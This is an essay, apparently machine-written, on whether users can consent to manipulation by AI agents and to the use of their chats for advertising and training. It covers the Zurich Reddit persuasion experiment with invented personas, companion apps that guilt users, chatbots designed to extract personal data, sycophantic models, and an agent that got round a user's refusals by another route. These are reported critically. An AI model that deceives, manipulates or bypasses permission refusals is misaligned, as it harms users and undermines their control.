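People sometimes seem to consent to influence that would otherwise be manipulation. A smoker pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust him. A runner asks her coach to shame her whenever she makes excuses. An audience buys tickets for a magic show, knowing that the magician will misdirect their attention. None of these people has been wronged. If people can waive their rights over their bodies by agreeing to surgery, it would be strange if they couldn't waive a right against manipulation.

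The philosopher Sophie Gibert makes the stronger argument that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so much of it would need no consent. In one of her examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap by comparison. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent about playing it safe until he takes foolish risks. If these tactics wrong nobody, an AI agent could presumably use similar ones without consent.

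Parmer (*Manipulation in Work and Play*, 2024) replies that the morality of such tactics is in dispute. He thinks that where they are acceptable, it is because of shared conventions in competitive activities that benefit the people involved. The taunted player is in a game where players expect to unsettle each other. The customer also knows that the saleswoman works for the shop and can be on his guard. Ruth has less reason to be on her guard with an agent that has spent months helping her write to her landlord.

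The smoker, the runner and the audience all know what the other person is trying to do to them. The smoker and the runner chose the goal, and the audience chose to be fooled for fun. There are also limits on what the other person may do. The hypnotist may not give the smoker a craving for a product he sells, and the magician may not keep a watch he borrows. The smoker can stop by cancelling his next session, the runner by dismissing her coach, and the audience by walking out.

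Continuing to talk to an AI agent meets these conditions poorly when the company has an aim of its own. Ruth knew from the banner that the company would show her ads, but the banner didn't mention any effect on the agent's answers. If the agent began to steer her towards a sponsor's sleep app, she wouldn't know its aim. She wanted to sleep, and the company might help her do that only when it was profitable. Nobody had told her of any limits. She could close the window, but if the effect was like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, a good part of it might remain a month later.

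She could, however, meet all the conditions by typing a request. Suppose she writes, "For the next two weeks, make me feel guilty if I'm still talking to you after eleven." She has chosen the goal and the method and set a time limit, and she can cancel whenever she likes. If the agent then makes her feel guilty at midnight, she has consented to it. Someone who asks an agent to play a lying suspect in a murder mystery has similarly consented to its lies about the murder. A user can therefore consent to manipulation through conversation when her words are about the manipulation.

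A company might say that this asks too much of ordinary advertising. Everybody knows that ads try to sell things, and people accept a salesman's charm even though they have no say in his goals. This seems right for ads that users can recognise, such as a labelled box below a reply. Users can discount what they know to be a sales pitch, so the company hardly needs special permission to make one. The argument doesn't extend to advice that looks impartial, because users don't know there is anything to discount.

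### Agreeing to what one can't see

A person can't consent to a particular hidden influence, because if the company describes it in enough detail for her to consent, it is no longer hidden.

A person can agree to a kind of influence without knowing exactly how it will work. A magician's audience doesn't know which coin he will palm, and volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them about certain details. Disclosure doesn't always stop the influence from working, either. The readers who saw "Sponsored" labels chose sponsored books almost as often as those who didn't. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, an influence arguably stops being manipulation once a person knows enough to look out for it. Her knowledge would then make the influence less objectionable without giving anyone permission to manipulate her.

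General consent of this kind depends on knowing when the influence will happen and when it will stop. A magician's audience knows that the deception will end with the show. If Ruth agreed that her agent could "sometimes" steer her towards sponsors, she could not tell which replies were advice and which were advertising. She would have to distrust all of them or forget the agreement, and most people would probably forget.

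A more serious objection is that influence can alter the judgement a person would need to withdraw her consent. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) begins with a guest who admires an ornament and takes it home after his host offers it as a gift. He seems to have done nothing wrong. But suppose that, because he wanted the ornament, he had spent months persuading the host that possessions were a burden. The host still gives it willingly, but the guest can't rely on that willingness in quite the same way, since he produced it for his own benefit.

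An agent could do the same to a user's consent. If Ruth found the ads switch and asked her agent whether to use it, she would be taking advice from software whose owner earns more if she leaves it on. The companion apps that respond to a goodbye with guilt or a teasing hook also try to influence the user just as she is trying to stop talking.

This objection can easily rule out valid consent too. Teachers, friends and books all shape the judgement people later use to assess them, and a student can still validly choose to stay at university because her lecturers have made her love the subject. The objection has to be limited to influence that is aimed at the consent itself or is strong enough to stop someone from reconsidering.

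People have ways to guard against that. The runner may tell her coach to ignore her pleas during a run, but she decides the next morning, away from him, whether to keep him on. Similarly, a user could agree to a fixed period of influence and review it afterwards on a settings page that the agent can't change.

Even then, her satisfaction would not be a very good guide. In tests that Naveed and Fain ran alongside their user studies, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. Under this pressure, the version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9% for accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet people who used them rated the ordinary version as more trustworthy. If a user renews her consent because she trusts the agent, she may trust it because it agrees with her.

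### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments.

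Some of these comments were written in the voices of invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and the researchers used these guesses to tailor the argument. The researchers told this model that members had given informed consent, although nobody had asked them.

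According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments received deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Personalisation made little difference, as about 18% of personalised comments and 17% of generic ones received deltas.

The case is a hard test for consent because the members wanted other people to persuade them. They had knowingly chosen this and could stop reading at any time. By posting, they invited persuasion about as clearly as anyone could. But the invitation was limited by the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments, and by members' expectation that stories of personal experience would come from people who had lived through them. A reader who invited persuasion had not invited a made-up account of rape, which gives her a false reason to change her mind.

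The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, that the subject was important, and that they couldn't have run the study if they had told people. The subject is clearly important, but the last point is weaker than it looks, since Gallegos and colleagues found that people were about as persuadable when they knew an AI had written a message. Telling people would mainly have ruled out the invented life stories. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr have since studied the same kind of persuasion with participants who had signed up for research.

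The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

European law doesn't leave the most harmful manipulation to individual consent. Article 5 of the AI Act, in force for these practices since 2 February 2025, forbids companies to sell or use an AI system when all of the following are true:

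1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in similarly harmful ways. Companies that break either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

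The article contains no exception for people who consent. The European Parliament had proposed exempting subliminal systems used for approved therapy if patients gave specific informed consent, but the final law deals with treatment only in recital 29. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes the main wording of the Parliament's 2023 draft, which is very close to the final law.

Recital 29 says that the ban should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental illness or physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards. One example it gives of those standards is the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives. A psychologist could therefore use an AI system to weaken a patient's phobia by methods he doesn't consciously notice, provided he had agreed to the treatment and she followed the rules of her profession.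 In this setting, consent helps make the treatment lawful, but a professional and a body of medical standards also protect the patient. Asking an ordinary AI agent about insomnia doesn't make the conversation medical treatment.

Outside medicine, consent can still matter indirectly. If a smoker understands what a hypnosis app will do and chooses it for that reason, the app may not have impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and helping him stop smoking isn't a significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban use a similar example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, and conclude that the discomfort of quitting would not count as significant harm.

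Recital 29 also mentions techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so a company couldn't escape the ban just by announcing that its agent was manipulative and treating the user's next message as acceptance.

The ban is narrow and excludes most advertising. The recital states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. If Ruth lived in Lyon and the agent frightened her into paying for a useless sleep app, other consumer laws might help her, but her loss would probably be too small for Article 5 to apply. If the agent used her fear of losing her job to covertly steer her into a ruinous loan, the harm could well be significant enough. The company could not defend itself by showing that she had read the banner and kept typing.

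## What could make consent meaningful, or take its place?

European law bans the most harmful manipulation even if users have agreed to it, but it lets companies use chats in many ordinary ways if users consent. If Ruth's next message is poor evidence that she agrees, the company could ask her properly, or the law could make less depend on her answer. The problem is wider than AI, and *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes how American law has come to rely more on consent while doubts about it have grown.

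### Separate questions and fair buttons

A company can ask for a separate yes or no for each use of a chat and make both answers equally easy to give. The layout of the buttons can change people's answers. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), removing the "reject all" button from the first page of a cookie notice led 22 to 23 more people in every 100 to accept. Only 12.6% of the websites the researchers checked showed the accept and reject buttons on the same page.

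"Dark patterns" are designs that manipulate people into choices against their interests. *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) summarises a study in which dark patterns made people accept a costly service almost four times as often, and less-educated people were easier to influence.

Designers can also push people towards refusing. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports that more people refused when refusal was the default or when agreeing took more effort. Those refusals are no better evidence of what people want than the acceptances sites get by hiding the refuse button.

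Most people ignore or close a consent request if they can. *Senseful Consense* (2026) summarises a study in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed a cookie banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. A website that counted ignoring or closing the banner as agreement would have recorded 934 acceptances per thousand visitors instead of 254. Ruth's company treated her this way.

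Medical researchers have been asking separate consent questions for longer. The CHRIS study has collected health data and samples from 13,393 adults in a rural part of northern Italy since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) explains that participants record their choices on screen and can later change many of them online or by phone. To take part, they must agree to some things, such as having their samples stored, but they can refuse to have their data shared with other institutions.

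Almost everyone agreed to sharing with research partners (99.7%) and through scientific databases (98.6%). They differed more about what should happen if they died or lost the capacity to decide. Most wanted the research to continue, but 1,161 wanted their data and samples anonymised and 653 wanted them destroyed. A single "I agree" would not have recorded these differences.

Only 22 participants changed any of their choices between 2011 and 2018. But participants in a survey said they valued the option, and it costs little to provide, so a company could be wrong to conclude from low use that nobody needs it. There is less evidence that such systems improve the experience in other ways. *Evaluation of CTRL*, a study of a similar Australian platform, also found that people made different choices, but it had too little data to tell whether the platform affected their trust, knowledge or satisfaction.

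### Checking that people understand

A company could also check that people know what they are agreeing to. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer propose a legal standard of "demonstrably informed consent", which would require the company to produce reliable evidence that people know this.

Both also worked on a trial of the idea. Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents of young children to decide whether their child could use a learning website. The parents saw its privacy policy in one of six formats, then had to answer at least five of six questions about it correctly from memory to pass.

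Parents who saw plain text read for a median of ten seconds, and 17.4% of them passed. A version with timed slides raised the pass rate to 41.7% but took a median of 70 seconds. In three of the formats, parents could consent even if they failed, and 97.3% of those who failed consented. Most parents in the trial nevertheless said they had read and understood the policy.

In the other three formats, parents who failed could review the policy and try again, but they had to pass before they could consent. Only 67 of 151 passed within two attempts, so the rule would have turned away more than half. That seems too strict for an ordinary website. By Millum and Bromwich's standard, a person can give permission without remembering five facts about a policy. A company that wanted to use Ruth's health chats for advertising could ask her only what it wants to use and whether she can refuse and keep the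 service.

### How often to ask

People may pay most attention to a question when they are about to reveal something. When a panel appeared at that moment in Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo's experiment, half of the students used privacy settings they had previously ignored.

But AI agents that act through other services often ask for permission before each step, and people soon tire of answering. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Options, Not Clicks* that repeated prompts lead users to click "Allow" by reflex, or to choose "Always Allow" and so permit more than they intended. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Even careful refusals are of little use if the agent can get around them. One practitioner had refused several requests, but the agent carried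 on by another route.

In *Dark and Bright Patterns*, people who were more tired of privacy decisions were more likely to agree to consent requests, so a company can get more people to agree by asking repeatedly. Corren, in *Consent Burden*, argues that regulators should count the work these requests impose on people, as they already count the cost of regulation to firms.

Richards and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that digital consent works best when people have to choose infrequently, can easily picture the possible harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. These conditions can help decide which questions are worth asking. A single question about using health chats for ads could meet all three. A prompt before every message would fail the first, and a question about training might fail the second, because people find it hard to picture what a model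 will do with their words.

Companies could ask for consent less often if each answer lasted for a fixed period. Under the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, people could refuse with a single click, and companies could not ask again about the same purpose for six months, according to Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe*.

Long-lasting consent is risky because people may not foresee everything it will cover. American law used to require a video company to get a customer's consent each time it disclosed what she had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed one blanket consent to last two years. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, cites the objection that people who agree in advance may forget that they wouldn't want others to know about some videos. Ruth could make the same mistake if she agreed while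 thinking about recipes. Over six months, she might also talk to the agent about something private on a sleepless night, so a limit on subjects would protect her better than an expiry date.

All these designs also depend on what happens to people who refuse. Guggenberger (2024), in *Consent as Friction*, sees asking for consent as a useful obstacle to data collection, but only if people can refuse without losing anything. OpenAI's training switch meets that condition, but its ad-free setting does not, because users who choose it get fewer messages.

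### Letting software answer

Software could answer consent requests for people who are tired of them. A user would state her preferences once, and her browser or agent would pass them on to each company. Solove describes two earlier attempts, P3P and Do Not Track, which began with fanfare but became irrelevant. Neither the United States nor the European Union made companies obey a Do Not Track signal.

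The Commission's proposal would have required companies to respect such signals. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that the Council removed this requirement from its draft in June 2026, after lobbying in which Google played a central role. Cornelißen reports that the position the Council agreed in October contains no such duty for browsers either, though the European Parliament could still try to restore it. Germany has its own scheme, but Freshfields notes that companies don't have to take part.

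Solove doubts that software can make these decisions well, because they depend on the risks and benefits of each case. This is a good objection to software that guesses what a user would want, but a weaker one to software that applies a rule the user has chosen. Li and colleagues built a system of the second kind, ConLeash, for agents that use other programs. Instead of "Always Allow", it lets the user limit the agent, for example to searching one folder, and asks again if the agent goes beyond that limit. In tests on recorded tasks, it let 98.3% of harmless actions through without asking and caught 99.4% of actions that exceeded the user's permission.

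Ruth could use a similar rule when her agent books a doctor's appointment. The agent could tell the clinic about her insomnia but would have to ask her before telling anyone else. However, a program on her device can't control what the company does with a message after receiving it. She would need a law requiring the company to respect her rule.

### Should the agent do the asking?

An agent could explain a request for consent better than a banner can. If the company asked to use Ruth's chats, she could reply, "Does that include what I told you about my sister?" and get an answer in plain words. She wouldn't have to search a privacy policy that may not mention the subject.

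But the agent could also talk her into agreeing. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more personal details to chatbots designed to extract them than to an ordinary one. A chatbot that offered sympathy in return was especially effective. Ruth's agent has had eight months to learn what reassures her, and its maker profits if she says yes.

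The agent could ask for consent fairly if the company kept it from persuading the user. The company could set the wording of the question in advance, let the agent answer factual queries but not recommend a choice, and put equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons outside the conversation. It should also accept a refusal and not have the agent raise the subject again the next evening.

Outsiders could test whether this worked by randomly assigning users to see the question on a plain screen or be asked by the agent. If more people agreed when the agent asked, but they understood no more about what they had agreed to than those who saw the screen, the agent would probably be persuading rather than informing them.

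### Changing one's mind after training

Withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. If Ruth withdraws before her message enters a training set, the company can leave it out. If she withdraws later, the company can delete its copy and exclude the message from the next model, but the current model may already have learned from it.

The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the message, which is far too expensive to do for each person. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. Suppose a company divides its training data into 20 equal parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove Ruth's message, it has to retrain only one of the 20 models.

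This saves less as more people withdraw. If 100 people each have one message in a randomly chosen part, the expected number of models that need retraining is 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 19.9. The company might as well collect the requests and retrain everything at intervals. Models trained on small parts of the data also tend to perform worse, which makes the method unattractive for large language models. Engineers can instead adjust a finished model to suppress what it learned from the withdrawn data, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone.

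King and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete the personal data they had used to train AI systems, along with the resulting algorithms. As of 2025, it had never done this to a major developer of language models. Such an order punishes unlawful training, but it isn't a practical remedy for a single user who withdraws her consent.

A delay before training would help her more. Half of the changes in the CHRIS study came within 18 days of the original choice. If an AI company waited 30 days before training on a chat, people who changed their minds in that time could withdraw their words completely. The company should also tell them in advance that they can't fully reverse the decision after that.

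Withdrawing consent is harder still when an agent has passed information on. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the withdrawal may not reach other agents or recipients. *Dynamic consent*, an early description of the approach used in CHRIS, suggests that people's preferences should travel securely with their data. A booking site could then receive notice that Ruth had withdrawn her permission, but it would still have to act on that notice.

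### Murky consent

Solove thinks better questions will never be enough. He argues that people can't predict what algorithms will do with their data, and that even experts can't fully understand it. A formal "yes" may make matters worse, because a company with a record of consent may feel entitled to do more. But he doesn't want to abolish consent, since some people want to exchange their data for discounts or free services.

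Instead, he wants the law to treat most consent to data use as "murky consent", something between full consent and none. It would give a company only a weak licence to use people's data, with four duties attached:

1. It must ask in a way that suits the risk, without trickery. A notice may be enough for a minor use, but a serious one needs an explicit yes or a warning that slows people down.
2. It must not use data in ways that people wouldn't reasonably expect.
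3. It must put their interests before its own.
4. It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

Under these rules, Ruth's banner might be enough to allow a saucepan ad beside a recipe. It would not be enough to allow a sleeping pill ad based on what she wrote at night, because that use is riskier and she had little reason to expect it. Solove gives the example of a company that adds AI training to its privacy notice. He would not count the notice as even murky consent unless people reasonably expect the training.

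Frischmann and Rajtmajer object that the law should change people's rights only when they have actually consented. Solove largely accepts that actual consent is missing, and asks what people would agree to if they could consent meaningfully. This is hypothetical consent, like a surgeon's guess about what an unconscious patient would agree to. His proposal, murky consent, is therefore better understood as a set of rules for treating people fairly when nobody knows whether they have agreed. That may be the most honest way to handle the many minor uses of data, while Frischmann and Rajtmajer's standard suits the few that matter most.

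### Loyalty, bans and Sealed Mode

Solove's third duty, loyalty, comes from the law on professionals such as doctors and lawyers, whose clients have to trust them with information and can't easily check how they use it. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies owe their users similar duties. He would let them make money from data, but not by winning users' trust and then betraying it. Richards and Hartzog also propose building the law around trust so it depends less on consent.

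A duty of loyalty suits an AI agent that people consult about their health and families, but it is harder to reconcile with advertising. Lina Khan and David Pozen pointed out in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit when users see more ads or reveal more. A general duty might therefore produce years of argument about which ads are disloyal. A specific rule, such as a ban on paid product recommendations, would be easier to enforce.

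Lawmakers could also ban some uses. Solove compares this with food safety law, which lets shoppers choose unhealthy food but doesn't let them consent to buying tainted food. A ban on using conversations about health to choose ads would work the same way and would resemble the promise Meta has already made.

Christakis proposes building protection into the product through a Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of an AI agent for sensitive subjects. It would allow no training or advertising, very little human review and only strictly limited storage. The agent would also keep anything it remembered from these conversations separate from the rest. Christakis doesn't insist on one technical design, but he wants measures such as encryption to limit what the company can do, so that users don't have to rely on its promises.

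This is difficult because the model has to read a message to answer it. One possible solution is to run the model on protected hardware whose contents the company's staff can't inspect. The company would also still need a way to detect danger, such as a user planning suicide. Christakis believes the mode could be feasible at scale, but he presents his recommendations as ideas that still need testing.

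### The case against relying less on consent

The most basic objection is that these rules are paternalistic. An adult may want ads for sleep products, or may want a future model to learn from her illness so that it helps others. Solove acknowledges that people rarely decide anything with full information, so a law that overrode every imperfect choice would leave them hardly any freedom. This is a strong argument against banning uses that people might knowingly want, but it does little to justify using their words by default without asking. Lawmakers could make a protected mode the default and let people leave it by explicit choice.

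Restrictions could also reduce what companies earn from each free user, which might lead them to offer less. Advertising brings OpenAI substantial revenue, and many of its users couldn't afford a subscription, so the poorest would lose most from any cuts. But a rule against using health chats to target ads would still allow ads based on chats about recipes, so it needn't end free access. A company that says it can't survive without the more intrusive ads should have to show its figures.

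AI companies might also build worse models. King and colleagues describe a shortage of new training data, and developers learn from real conversations where their models fail. People who volunteer their chats may differ from everyone else, so a model trained only on theirs could serve other users badly, which is a serious problem, especially in medicine. Still, nearly all CHRIS participants agreed to share their data when researchers asked them clearly. A company selling ads shouldn't expect the same trust, but it also can't assume that most people would refuse.

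Finally, regulators may know less than users about what users want. An official can't tell whether Ruth would find an ad for a sleep app intrusive or useful, and a rule written today may not suit next year's agents. The duties Solove proposes could also favour large companies, because he deliberately leaves their limits uncertain, and small firms have fewer lawyers to interpret them. If every company used chats for advertising, people might come to expect it, which could weaken the duty to respect their expectations.

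These are good reasons to keep bans narrow and to leave ordinary preferences to users. But users know very little about how a company stores, combines and sells access to what it learns from them, and regulators can demand that information. Regulators can also survey users before writing a rule. Very few people in Malki's survey were unconcerned about health chats leading to targeted ads, so a default against the practice would suit far more people than it would frustrate.

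### Two different Novembers

Suppose that, instead of showing the banner on 1 November, Ruth's company had asked her whether it could choose ads based on what she wrote from then on, and whether it could include conversations about health. Each question had a "yes" and a "no" button of the same size, and the company promised that she would lose nothing by refusing. Her answers would last six months. She tapped "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

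The company would then have her real permission to show her an ad for saucepans beside a recipe. When she wrote about her sleep, she wouldn't have to remember the settings or decide again, because her earlier "no" would apply. The company would still have to recognise which messages were about health. If she asked for a supper that wouldn't keep her awake, its software might classify this as only a recipe request, so the company ought to leave out any message it can't confidently classify.

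Now suppose the company had asked Ruth nothing but had built a Sealed Mode that started automatically when a conversation turned to health. She would type the same question at ten past three and get the same help. The company would not train on her message or use it for ads, whether or not she had read a notice.

She would give up some convenience. If she wanted the agent to take her insomnia into account when she asked what to cook the next evening, she would have to mention it again. She would also see ads for sleep apps only if she looked for them.
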